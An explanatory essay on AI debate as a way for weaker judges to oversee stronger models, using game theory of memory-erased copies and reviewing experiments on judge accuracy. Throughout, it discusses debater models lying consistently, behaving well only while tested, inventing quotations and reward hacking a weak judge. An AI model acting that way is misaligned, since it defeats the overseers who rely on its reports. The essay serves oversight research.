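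Independent copies are also harder to arrange than they look. They can share training, because the theory lets provers agree on a strategy before the questioning starts. But no copy may learn what the others were asked, so a shared file or tool could ruin the test. Sending one copy several questions in a single message could also ruin it, because the answer to one could then depend on the others. In an early version of their paper, Fortnow and colleagues made the related assumption that several rounds of questioning run at the same time would behave like separate rounds, and later found that this was false. It is safest to put each question to a fresh copy.

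## Is honesty still the best strategy when debaters forget?

A memory-erased copy doesn't remember the debate, and it has to answer questions before anyone can tell it where Bob will attack. A small game separates the effects of these two constraints.

### One lie under three sets of rules

Alice's argument has two premises that share an ambiguous phrase, like "the iceberg" in the physics debate. The first premise is true only if the phrase has a narrow meaning (just the ice), and the second only if it has a wide one (the ice and the air). Bob attacks one premise, and Alice must defend it using a single meaning.

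| Alice's meaning | Bob attacks premise 1 | Bob attacks premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | lie survives | lie fails |
| Wide | lie fails | lie survives |

The outcome depends on who has to choose first:

- If Alice chooses her meaning after seeing the attack, she picks the one that fits, and the lie always survives.
- If they choose at the same time, neither can do better than toss a coin. When Alice picks the narrow meaning with probability a and Bob attacks premise 1 with probability b, the lie survives with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Setting either a or b to one half makes this one half, whatever the other player does.
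- If Bob sees her meaning before he attacks, he goes for the premise that it makes false, and the lie never survives.

Alice has a perfect memory in all three versions. Her chances halve if she can't see Bob's choice and fall to zero if he can see hers, so the order of commitment and challenge matters more here than how much anyone remembers.

Kovařík and Carey use the general rule behind this in their model of debate:

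max over x of min over y of f(x, y) ≤ min over y of max over x of f(x, y)

One player chooses x to make f large, and the other chooses y to make it small. The left side is the result when the player choosing x moves first, and the right side is the result when that player moves second. Moving second never hurts, so the second debater in their model has an edge. They address this by picking who starts at random. In the iceberg game, that would give Alice 50%, the average of 100% and 0%, which is no better for Bob than if both chose at the same time.

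Simultaneous choice also protects Bob less as arguments get longer. Suppose an argument has ten premises and ten possible meanings, and each meaning makes a different premise false. If both debaters choose at random, Bob picks the false premise one time in ten, so the lie survives 90% of the time. If he learns the meaning before choosing, he can still catch the lie every time.

### What it means to forget

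Game theorists describe what a player knows using *information sets*, which are groups of positions in the game that the player can't tell apart. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of *perfect recall*. A player has perfect recall if, for any two positions in the same information set, the player passed through the same earlier information sets and made the same choices on the way to both. This means the player never forgets what it knew or did.

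When both debaters choose at once, Alice still has perfect recall, because she never knew Bob's choice and so can't have forgotten it. But if two copies of Alice answer questions separately and we treat them as one player, that player lacks perfect recall, because it has forgotten its first answer by the time it gives the second.

This kind of forgetting affects how a player can use chance. A *pure strategy* fixes one choice at each information set. A *mixed strategy* picks a whole pure strategy at random before the game starts, while a *behavioural strategy* makes a separate random choice at each information set. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall can achieve the same results with either a mixed or a behavioural strategy.

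The theorem doesn't hold for Alice's copies. With a mixed strategy, she tosses one coin before the debate, and both copies say "narrow" if it lands heads and "wide" if it lands tails. They always agree, and Bob can't predict their answer. With a behavioural strategy, each copy tosses its own coin, and they contradict each other half the time. They can avoid this by always giving the same fixed answer, but then Bob can predict it.

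### A team that cannot talk

Carminati and colleagues treat a forgetful player as equivalent to a team whose members, like bridge partners, want the same result but can't communicate during the game. A mixed strategy corresponds to a team that coordinates before play begins, and a behavioural strategy to one that doesn't.

When a debater is questioned through memory-erased copies, the copies form a team of this kind, as do the separated provers in interactive proofs. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) compares such provers to suspects "who have worked long and hard to prepare a joint alibi". In its formal model, the provers share an endless tape of random digits, which serves the same purpose as Alice's single coin toss, but they can't anticipate random questions.

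Separating the copies therefore stops Alice from making up answers to suit the debate, but not from following a story she fixed in advance. In the iceberg example, a fixed story doesn't help her, because either meaning makes one premise false. But suppose she invents a measurement from an earlier experiment that supports both premises, and the judge can't check it. The table then gains a row in which the lie survives either attack, so it doesn't matter who chooses first, and every copy can repeat the lie.

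Experiments with people show a similar difference between planned and improvised lies. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* reviews research in which interviewers questioned the members of each pair separately. When the questions were predictable, lying pairs agreed with each other as much as truthful pairs did. They agreed less when the questions were unexpected, such as those about spatial details. The level of agreement on unexpected questions distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 60% to 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Another study in the review found truthful people more consistent than liars on both kinds of question.

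People can also repeat a prepared story across several interviews. According to *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, earlier research found liars as consistent as truth-tellers, presumably because they took care to repeat themselves. The interviewers in this study made that harder by asking focused questions, telling people not to delay their answers, leaving a longer gap between interviews, and not warning them about the second one. Liars then contradicted themselves more and gave more evasive answers. Questions about minor details exposed no more inconsistency than questions about the main events.

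Surprise questions would probably work less well against an AI debater than these results suggest. Two people who improvise usually invent different answers, but two copies of a model have had the same training and may invent the same one. Bob could get around this by asking the copies different questions whose answers have to fit together, as in the radio-mast example. He might ask one copy when the measurement took place and another which instrument was used, then check whether that instrument was available on that date.

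### Games with no stable strategy

The honest equilibrium described at the start requires a pair of strategies that neither debater wants to change. A finite game with perfect recall always has an equilibrium, though it may not be an honest one. When players forget, the game may have no equilibrium.

Barnes and colleagues compare cross-examination to a rock-paper-scissors game between teams, in which teammates lose if their moves differ. A short calculation shows that this game has no equilibrium if teammates randomise separately.

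Suppose it had one. Both teams have the same options, so each team's strategy would have to break even, or better, against anything the other team did. Let r, p and s be the probabilities that both teammates play rock, paper or scissors, and let m be the probability that they play different moves. Against a team that always plays rock, they win with paper and lose with scissors or a mismatch, so breaking even requires the first of these conditions. The other two come from opponents that always play paper or always play scissors:

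- p ≥ s + m
- s ≥ r + m
- r ≥ p + m

Adding the three lines gives 0 ≥ 3m, so the teammates can never mismatch. If they choose separately, they can guarantee a match only by always playing the same move, and another move beats it. If both teammates could see a secret die, they could play each move together a third of the time, and the game would have an equilibrium.

*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives a counterexample showing that an equilibrium in behavioural strategies need not exist. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a variation of it as a football penalty. The shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets her choice, and picks again just before kicking. She scores only if both choices match and the goalkeeper dives the other way. Her payoff is 3 for a goal and −1 otherwise.

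If the goalkeeper dives left or right at random, the shooter should always pick the same side, which scores half the time and earns her 1 on average. But then the goalkeeper should always dive to that side. If she randomises both choices so that he can't predict her side, they match only half the time, so she scores a quarter of the time and earns 0 on average. She can guarantee herself an average of at most 0, but the goalkeeper has no strategy that is sure to keep her below 1. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when these two values are equal.

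The same numbers apply if Alice, the liar, is questioned through two copies and Bob has to choose his attack before he reads their answers. Suppose the lie survives only if the copies agree on a meaning and that meaning fits the attack. Alice can guarantee a 25% chance of success if the copies randomise separately, and 50% if they share a secret coin. The coin restores the equilibrium but doubles her guaranteed chance, so a designer might prefer the unstable game without it.

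In another example, even a single repeated decision is enough to rule out an equilibrium. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, imagine a driver fleeing from a policeman along a road with two exits that she can't tell apart. At each exit, she continues with probability p. A camera catches her if she takes the second exit. The policeman waits at the first exit with probability q and farther along the road otherwise, so she escapes with probability

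p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This curve bends upward in p wherever q is above zero, so either always exiting or always continuing beats any mixture. But whichever she chooses, the policeman can wait where that choice takes her.

There is probably no quick way to test whether a given debate protocol has this problem. Tewolde and colleagues prove that distinguishing games with an equilibrium from games without even an approximate one is Σ₂P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder.

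However much debaters forget, two who play the same honest strategy are still in equilibrium if that strategy wins at least half the time against every alternative. If no honest strategy does that well, training would still have some equilibrium to settle into with perfect recall, but might have none when debaters forget. They might then keep replacing one prepared lie with another as their opponents learned to attack each one, and their behaviour would depend on when training stopped.

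### What training might find instead

One way around the problem is to require only a *multiselves equilibrium*, in which each copy gives its best answer assuming the others won't change theirs. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has one, even when players forget.

A multiselves equilibrium may be a bad strategy. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a forgetful player chooses twice and earns 2 for choosing right both times, 1 for choosing left both times, and nothing for a mismatch. Choosing left twice is a multiselves equilibrium because switching only one of the choices would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0.

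In a debate, "right" could stand for the truth and "left" for a particular lie. A judge who can't tell which is which penalises two copies for contradicting each other, and gives them somewhat more credit for agreeing on the truth than on the lie. If each copy lies with probability p, the average reward is

p² + 2(1 − p)²

The model's expected reward rises with p, its probability of lying, whenever p is above two thirds. If a model already lies that often, training that improves its reward in small steps will teach it to lie every time, even though always being honest would earn twice as much. Punishing contradictions between copies could therefore reinforce a lie that the model already tells.

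In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding good strategies for a single forgetful player. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard, and a commercial solver that guarantees an optimal answer failed on all but tiny problems. They therefore used methods that look for local optima, which are strategies that no small change would improve, on 61 test problems. A family of methods called regret matching, which shifts probability towards choices that would have done better, usually converged much faster than gradient descent and found strategies at least as good. These were single-player problems, so the result doesn't show that regret matching would stabilise a debate between two language models.

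Barnes and colleagues had a related worry about training. If the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a debater that lies a little less than before may gain nothing. A commenter on their post suggested that lying less would still help, because the more blatant liar tends to get caught first. For example, suppose one debater is caught lying in 20% of rounds and the other in 10%. In the first round where either is caught, the more blatant liar is the only one caught 64% of the time, and the other debater 29%. The commenter added that this depends on how judges treat lies about minor points.

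Forgetting can also make honesty more attractive. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) describes an investment bot that a customer can test in a free trial before trusting it with money. If the bot can't remember whether the trial is over, it behaves well throughout, because trying to steal is too likely to expose it during the trial, and both sides profit. If it can remember, it will behave during the trial and steal afterwards. The customer expects this and walks away, leaving both worse off. In debate, this suggests making cross-examination hard to distinguish from the debate itself, because a copy of the debater that recognises the test can answer cautiously there and save its bolder claims for the judge.

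### Do the facts fix an honest debater's answers?

So far, forgetting has mostly seemed a problem for liars. An honest debater's copies can agree without any plan, because the facts determine what they should say. Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) prove a similar result in *Complex Questionnaires*. An interviewer wants to grant a request to some people and refuse it to others, based on facts that only they know. With a sufficiently complex questionnaire, the interviewer can make the right decision about everyone who answers truthfully and almost eliminate a cheat's chance of success. But the theorem assumes that cheats have a limited ability to work out which answers the interviewer will accept, which might not be true of a debater much more capable than its judge.

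The argument is also weaker when a question's meaning depends on context. A reader commenting on the post by Barnes and colleagues gave the example of a calculation in which x is 2 before a squaring step and 4 after it. Two honest copies could answer "2" and "4" if they saw different parts of the calculation. The reader thought that showing them the context would probably solve this. Showing the context gives a liar no extra help as long as it ends before Bob's attack.

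Honest copies can also disagree because they are uncertain. Suppose an honest debater is 70% sure that a study is sound. If each copy has to say "sound" or "unsound", and says "sound" 70% of the time, two copies will disagree in 42% of cases. They would agree if they could both answer "70%", so a protocol that compares copies should accept probabilities. A liar could then also avoid being specific by answering "50%" to everything.

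The hardest case is an honest debater that learns something from its opponent. Suppose Alice sincerely believes that no doctor in the drug trial knew who was taking the drug. Bob then quotes a page of the report she had missed, which shows that two doctors knew. She changes her answer but, as with a corrected slip, a copy of her from before the quotation will still give the old one. Showing the copy the quotation would update it. But if Alice were lying, this would also reveal Bob's line of attack to the copy, and she would again be choosing her answer after Bob had chosen his target.

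One possible compromise is to question a copy of the debater that has seen the quotation and one that hasn't, and show the judge both answers. How the answers differ is some evidence of why the debater changed its answer. The liar in the iceberg game always changes her meaning to rescue the premise under attack, while a debater that has learned it was wrong will often concede something. This isn't proof, since an honest debater can also learn something that helps its case.

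### When Bob or the judge cannot look back

The three versions of the iceberg game limited what the debaters knew when they chose. Now suppose Alice states her meaning early in the debate, and the rules limit who can still see that statement when Bob attacks. She remembers it and is free to contradict it.

| Who can see Alice's stated meaning | Chance that the lie survives |
|---|---|
| Bob and the judge | 0% |
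| Only the judge | 50% |
| Only Bob | depends on whether the judge believes him |
| Neither | 100% |

If only the judge can see the statement, Alice has to stick to it, but Bob has to guess which premise it makes false. If neither the judge nor Bob can see it, Alice can wait for Bob's attack and then pick whichever meaning answers it, as if she had never committed to anything.

If only Bob can see it, he attacks the right premise, and Alice changes her meaning and denies it. Her lie then goes undetected unless the judge believes Bob's account of what she said. A judge who always believed such accusations would catch every liar in this position, but would also let a dishonest Bob defeat an honest Alice by attributing an invented statement to her.

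Bob may see only part of the debate. If the judge has the full record and Bob has a probability v of seeing the statement he needs, the lie survives with probability (1 − v)/2. When Bob sees a random 80% of the earlier statements, this is 10%. A fixed window that shows him only the last few turns is more dangerous, because Alice can work out what he no longer sees. She can state her meaning early, wait until that statement has dropped out of his view, and then rely on the ambiguous phrase, which raises the lie's chance of surviving back to 50%.

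Making Alice forget her statement too doesn't fix this. Suppose she chose her original meaning at random, and only the judge can still see it. After Bob attacks, she picks the meaning that fits, which matches the record half the time, so her lie is as likely to succeed as if she had remembered. Hiding the same amount of the transcript from both debaters therefore raises the liar's chance of success from zero to one half.

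## What happens in experiments when debaters see less of the exchange?

The evidence on this question is indirect, because none of the main studies of AI debate seems to have hidden different parts of the transcript from the debaters and counted the contradictions that came to light. Researchers have varied other things, such as whether the debaters can read each other's arguments at all and how many turns they get, and have measured the judge's accuracy without counting contradictions.

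### Two cases written blind

Early experiments compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single debater argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, when people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When AI models argued instead, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies, too close to tell apart. But a consultancy leaves out the opposing case, so this comparison can't show what debaters gain by reading each other's arguments.

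In *double consultancy*, two debaters argue for opposite answers without seeing anything the other writes, and the judge reads both cases together. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) introduced it as one of several comparisons with debate. The questions were about short stories. The debaters, trained versions of the small model Llama 3 8B, could read the story, while the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. Each side made two speeches. In the debates, both sides wrote their first speech without seeing the other's, then read it and replied.

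Over 433 questions, the judge's accuracy was:

- 68% after a single consultancy;
- 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two separate consultancies, one for each answer;
- 75% after a double consultancy;
- 77% after a debate.

Debate beat single consultancy by nine percentage points, and seven of those points remained when neither side saw the other's arguments. Most of the benefit came from having both cases to compare. The other two points may come from a difference in training rather than from the exchange. The debaters had trained in debates and the consultants in single consultancies, and this training made the debaters quote the story more and the consultants quote it less.

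One of the transcripts suggests why the replies had so little effect. The debaters disagree about whether a family is travelling through space as missionaries or to make money. Each replies that the other's case is "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words, Grampa's in one reply and Reba's in the other. A judge who can't read the story learns almost nothing from these replies.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, got a worse result for debate. They collected 620 expert-level questions on which two models had disagreed and exactly one was right. GPT-4o debated Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 debated Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which averaged 19.6% on the questions without help. Each side had five turns in both debate and double consultancy. The judges averaged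 57.0% after double consultancy and 49.2% after debate, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two answers.

Jiang and colleagues write that formats with interaction generally did better than double consultancy. That is true of the new format they propose, but debate did worse than double consultancy in eight of their twelve combinations of questions, debaters and judge. Breaking both studies down by type of question shows where the differences lie. The figures for Jiang and colleagues are simple averages over both pairs of debaters and both judges.

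| Questions | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues, easier | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Arnesen and colleagues, harder | 62.0% | 65.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues, GPQA (graduate science) | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues, SuperGPQA (many graduate subjects) | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam | 55.3% | 38.2% |

In the story experiment, letting the debaters read each other made almost no difference on easy questions and helped a little on hard ones. In the other study, letting them do so was most harmful on Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest set. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a long exchange may overload the judge. The judges' weakness probably matters too, since a judge who can't tell a good reply from a bad one will mostly notice that every point has been answered.

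Neither study shows much about debaters who lie. The mistaken debaters in the second study had reached their wrong answers sincerely, and the debate rules then forbade them to change their minds. In the new format, called disagreement resolution, they could switch to the other side's answer, and the judges' accuracy rose to 62.1%. Always siding with the stronger model in each pair would have done slightly better, at 64.6%. Letting debaters switch also risked losing correct answers, as 36.1% of GPT-4o's recorded decisions in this format were switches from the right answer to the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues assume that both debaters are trying to find the truth, whereas a liar would wait for its opponent to give in.

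### A second consultant or a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also uses the name "double consultancy", but for an arrangement without assigned sides. Two consultants independently solved the same programming problem, and each defended its own solution. They could agree, and both could be wrong. The judge decided separately whether each solution was correct.

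Elasky and colleagues score judges by *macro-F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge who accepts everything scores poorly. In their later post *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), one judge always agreed with the consultant and had an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

They tried the second consultant with two combinations of models, and describe the results as preliminary:

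| Consultants and judge | One consultant | Two consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.695 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.694 | 0.638 |

The improvement in the first row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), but the decline in the second probably isn't (p = 0.003). For the larger models, replacing the second consultant with a critic that had read the first consultant's solution worked much better, raising macro-F1 by 0.14 over a single consultancy, or by 0.07 with a simpler prompt for the judge. The smaller models gained nothing from the critic either.

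This differs from the story experiment, where a second case written without knowledge of the first brought most of the benefit. The judge there couldn't read the story, so a second case gave it new facts. The judge of the programming problems already had the full problem and the solution but couldn't find the mistake, and a second consultant who never looks at the first solution can't help it do that.

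### What the gap measures

The judge's accuracy after debate minus its accuracy after double consultancy gives the value of letting the debaters respond to each other. Arnesen and colleagues interpret this difference as a measure of refutation, which depends on how well the debaters refute each other and how much refutation affects the judge's decision. A debater can refute an opponent by exposing a contradiction, but also by supplying a missing fact, finding an error in a calculation, or showing that a quotation means something else. None of these studies separates these kinds of refutation.

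The drug trial shows how the comparison can leave out a contradiction. Alice contradicted herself only because Bob had read her first statement and asked about week three. In a double consultancy he can't do either, so the judge has no contradiction to overlook.

If Alice contradicts herself in a double consultancy, the judge can still notice, because it sees her whole case. Alice can also see her own earlier speeches, so the format doesn't test what happens when a liar forgets what it said. Being able to reply helps both sides, since Bob can attack Alice's weakest point and she can adapt her story to his attack, as she did with the iceberg. A gap of two points could therefore mean that replies have little effect, or that they help both sides a lot and the benefits nearly cancel out.

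### When only one side can see the other

Many recent experiments use an arrangement between double consultancy and full debate. Alice writes a solution, Bob reads and criticises it, and the judge decides. Alice never sees the criticism, so in the terms of the complexity results this is a zero-information debate. Comparing the results with those from a version where Alice can reply shows how much it matters that she sees Bob's criticism.

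In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, letting the judge see both sides' rebuttals after the first criticism had no measurable benefit. In the combinations of models where debate helped at all, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. In their later post, the full debate scored higher in four of the eight combinations of models and subjects, and the version without rebuttals scored higher in the other four. Judges in the story experiment were also just as accurate when each side gave only one speech and neither could reply to the other.

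One reason may be that the judge was mostly copying the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases it classified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that difference is probably because harder questions mislead both critics and judges. But a reply will seldom change the decision of a judge that copies the critic.

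These debates also weren't very adversarial. The critic could agree with the solution, and often should have. A commenter on the post objected that this "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with an assistant. Elasky and colleagues accepted that the format is collaborative and said they wanted to test the adversarial kind too. They had also tried having two debaters propose rival solutions, but dropped this because debaters rewarded only for the quality of their own answers had no reason to engage with each other. Without that incentive, seeing the opponent's case doesn't help much.

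### A reply for a weaker judge

Replies mattered more in Google DeepMind's training study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. They compared three formats:

1. The judge reads Alice's solution.
2. The judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's criticism.
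3. The judge reads Alice's solution, Bob's criticism and Alice's reply.

The same model plays Alice and Bob, and a word limit keeps the criticism and the reply short. The judge gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. If six of them favour Alice, she gets 0.75 points and Bob gets 0.25.

When the judge read only solutions, Alice gradually learned to write wrong ones that the judge would accept. Her accuracy reached 72.6% and then fell as training continued. When the judge also read Bob's criticism, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model rewarded by an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%. In preliminary runs, letting Alice reply brought no further benefit.

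The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone. The reply now helped. Both the judge's reliability and Alice's accuracy held up best with the solution, criticism and reply, less well without the reply, and worst with the solution alone. With the reply, the weakened judge produced a model almost as accurate as the one the normal judge produced without it.

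The most likely explanation is that a capable judge can check Bob's criticism against the solution, while a weak one needs Alice to do it. With the weakened judge, Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution, and she couldn't deny them because she had no reply. The judge had her complete solution throughout, but this didn't protect her when the judge couldn't or didn't check it.

Debate is meant for judges who can't check the work themselves, so this result is stronger evidence for letting both sides respond than the null results are against it. But some of the benefit may arise because the three-turn format also gives the judge more text from a stronger model.

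### Deeper debates without training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, controlled for the extra text in a study of 28 questions. It approximated training by *best-of-N* selection, generating many versions of a move and keeping the one the judge scored highest. For each question, the researchers generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of every solution and 20 replies to every criticism, or over 50,000 texts per question. This let them see what happened as each player became more selective.

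On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge liked best lowered accuracy, because the judge preferred some convincing wrong solutions. Adding a criticism removed this effect. Adding a reply raised accuracy further on programming problems and visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. The researchers then let the solver use as many extra words of private reasoning as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better than extra reasoning on the programming problems and puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

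Arcadia Alignment also tested whether optimising both sides helps. The solver's best solution faced either ordinary criticism or the criticism that most lowered the judge's opinion of it. The difference in final accuracy was within the margin of error. Arcadia Alignment calls this inconclusive, since stricter selection leaves fewer samples and makes the estimates noisier, and the questions may have been too easy for stronger criticism to matter. In a follow-up comment, a researcher reported that averaging the judge's scores over many criticisms helped a lot, while favouring the harshest ones added little except in programming debates with replies.

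Two criticisms from this study contradict each other, which can go unnoticed when each transcript is judged alone. They concern a program that is supposed to calculate how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point in a network. For three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle, the program's formula gives 6. The same model calculated the answer as 6 in one criticism and 4 in the other. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end, one step back to the middle, and an average of three more to reach the other end.

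The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after the first criticism and 0% after the second. The program was wrong, so the second verdict was right, but the judge reached it by trusting a false calculation. The two criticisms are effectively answers from two memory-erased copies of the critic. Comparing them would have shown that at least one was wrong, but each debate contained only one criticism.

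### One round behind

Many of these debates also routinely hide a little of the exchange from the debaters, who write at the same time in each round and see only earlier rounds. This prevents the second speaker from always having the last word, which can bias a judge.

It also means that nobody can answer the final round, so half of the speeches go unanswered in a two-round debate and a third in a three-round debate. A dishonest debater who has to contradict an earlier statement can wait until the last round, when the opponent can no longer point out the contradiction and the judge has to notice it alone.

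*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used this format with three rounds of up to 100 words per side. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while judges' accuracy in a consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

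The results for model judges varied much more. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a true or false belief to start from, debate raised its accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model with no assigned belief, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Debates also confused weak judges in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

People can evidently benefit from a debate in which each side is always one round behind. But the experiment had no version in which speakers took turns, so it can't show whether the delay helped or hurt. Each debater was also told to keep to one coherent line of argument, because the models tended to drift towards agreement. That instruction probably prevented some contradictions that a judge might otherwise have caught.

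### Hiding wrong answers

Hiding earlier statements clearly can help in one line of research, but the participants in it are working together. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers, answer again and vote. Nobody is assigned a side, and there is no separate judge. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) noticed that a copy with the right answer sometimes abandoned it after reading a wrong one.

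They tested two ways of hiding suspect answers before the second round. In one, the copies themselves labelled each answer as right, wrong or uncertain. In the other, the software kept only the answer with the lowest *perplexity*, the one whose wording the model found least surprising. The second method helped a model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B most clearly:

| What the copies could see | MATH | AIME 2024 |
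|---|---|---|
| All answers from the first round | 71.2% | 6.7% |
| Only the least surprising answer | 80.2% | 13.3% |
| Nothing (a vote among six independent answers) | 82.0% | 23.3% |

MATH and AIME are sets of competition problems. AIME 2024 has only 30, so the improvement from 6.7% to 13.3% is two extra problems. The copies did best when they never saw each other's work. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, copies of a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, instead did best when they could read everything. They scored 91.8% that way, compared with 89.0% with either kind of masking and 83.6% when they voted independently. Across all the models and tests, most changes from masking were small, and some were negative.

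Among copies that share a goal, a wrong answer does harm because the other copies might accept it. In a debate with a liar, Bob already knows that Alice's statement is false, and he needs it as evidence. Masking it would let Alice replace it with a better story. Masking also requires somebody to decide which statements are wrong. Copies that share a goal can do this themselves, but a liar would label the honest side's statements as wrong.

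### A direct test

A direct test would independently vary what the debaters see and what the judge sees. The debates could have four rounds, with Bob and then Alice speaking in each. Debaters with a restricted view would see only the previous round and what has been said so far in the current one. A judge with a restricted view would see only the final round.

| Debaters see | Judge sees | How a contradiction could come to light |
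|---|---|---|
| Everything | Everything | Bob points it out, and the judge can check |
| Everything | Final round | Bob points it out, but the judge has to take his word for it |
| Previous round | Everything | The judge has to notice it alone |
| Previous round | Final round | Nobody has both statements in view |

The experimenters would plant the contradictions. They could instruct Alice to say in round one that no doctor knew who was taking the drug, and in round three that the doctors lowered the dose for patients they saw taking it. Bob would respond in round four. If he can see only the previous round, he won't see her first statement.

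If experimenters plant contradictions instead of asking a model to lie and waiting for a mistake, they know how many there are to find. They also don't need the model to be a competent liar. In the Google DeepMind study, a model told to give wrong answers sometimes revealed that instruction by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

The two main outcomes would be the judge's accuracy and the exposure rate, which is the share of planted contradictions that somebody correctly identifies. The exposure rate would be counted separately for Bob's speeches and the judge's written explanation. If Bob exposes most contradictions but accuracy doesn't improve, the judge is failing to use them. If Bob misses most of them even with the full transcript, the problem lies with the debaters.

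Some contradictions should also be planted in honest debaters' statements. Otherwise, a judge could do well by voting against anyone who contradicts themselves, and the experiment would exaggerate how useful contradictions are. Other debates should include pairs of statements that sound contradictory but aren't, to show how often Bob makes false accusations. Debates with nothing planted would show how often liars contradict themselves on their own.

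Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time in one condition and 85% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.85 − 0.75)² ≈ 247

debates. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 250 debates in each of the four conditions, the experiment would need 1,000 verdicts. It would need only 500 debates if a model judged each one twice, once from the full transcript and once from the final round, with no memory of the other reading. What the debaters see affects what they write, so changing their view requires new debates.

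Showing that the two restrictions interact would take more verdicts, for example to show that a full transcript helps the judge only when the debaters have one too. If accuracy were 85% with everything visible and 75% in the other three conditions, the same calculation gives about 540 verdicts per condition. The experiment with human judges and simultaneous turns was also designed to test an interaction, in its case between the format and the judges' earlier beliefs. For that experiment, 200 participants in ten groups were calculated to be enough, but the effect it was designed to detect was much larger.

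The test should include at least two judges of different ability, because a reply helped only the weakened judge in the Google DeepMind study. It should also record whether each judge checks the debaters' claims for itself. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B and found that the model had verified the solution for itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A judge that only summarises what the debaters say could see the whole transcript and still miss a contradiction that neither of them mentions. The debates should also be short, because models may lose track of early statements in long dialogues even when nothing is hidden.

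## Can language models keep track of what was said in a debate?

A full transcript exposes contradictions only if someone uses it. An honest debater has to stay consistent with what it said twenty turns earlier, or it will look dishonest. Whoever keeps the record has to notice when two statements made far apart conflict. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, though mostly in ordinary conversations.

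### Reciting a rule and breaking it

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) measures how well models keep to a rule that a user sets early in a conversation. The user might ask for every answer in exactly three bullet points and then, without mentioning the rule again, ask questions that invite longer answers. After 3, 5, 7, 10 or 12 turns, another model checks whether the latest reply answers the question and obeys the rule.

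Seven models took this test 125 times each. DeepSeek-v4-Flash passed every time, five others passed between 90.4% and 98.4% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 62.4% of the time. The average pass rate hardly changed as the conversations grew longer, falling from 90.9% after three turns to 90.0% after twelve.

For each of the 79 failures, Zhu and Yuan asked the model, at the same point in a copy of the conversation, to list the rules it was under. In 70 cases (88.6%), it listed the rule it had just broken. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the proportion was almost as high without it, at 27 out of 32. In one case, a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product costing more than $50, and eight turns later it recommended $349 headphones.

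This procedure closely resembles cross-examination because one copy of the model states its commitments and another acts on them. The result makes it harder for Bob to show that Alice is dishonest. If a copy of Alice gives one answer and Alice herself later gives another, she may have changed her story to escape his attack, or she may have made the kind of mistake most of these models made even when nobody was attacking them.

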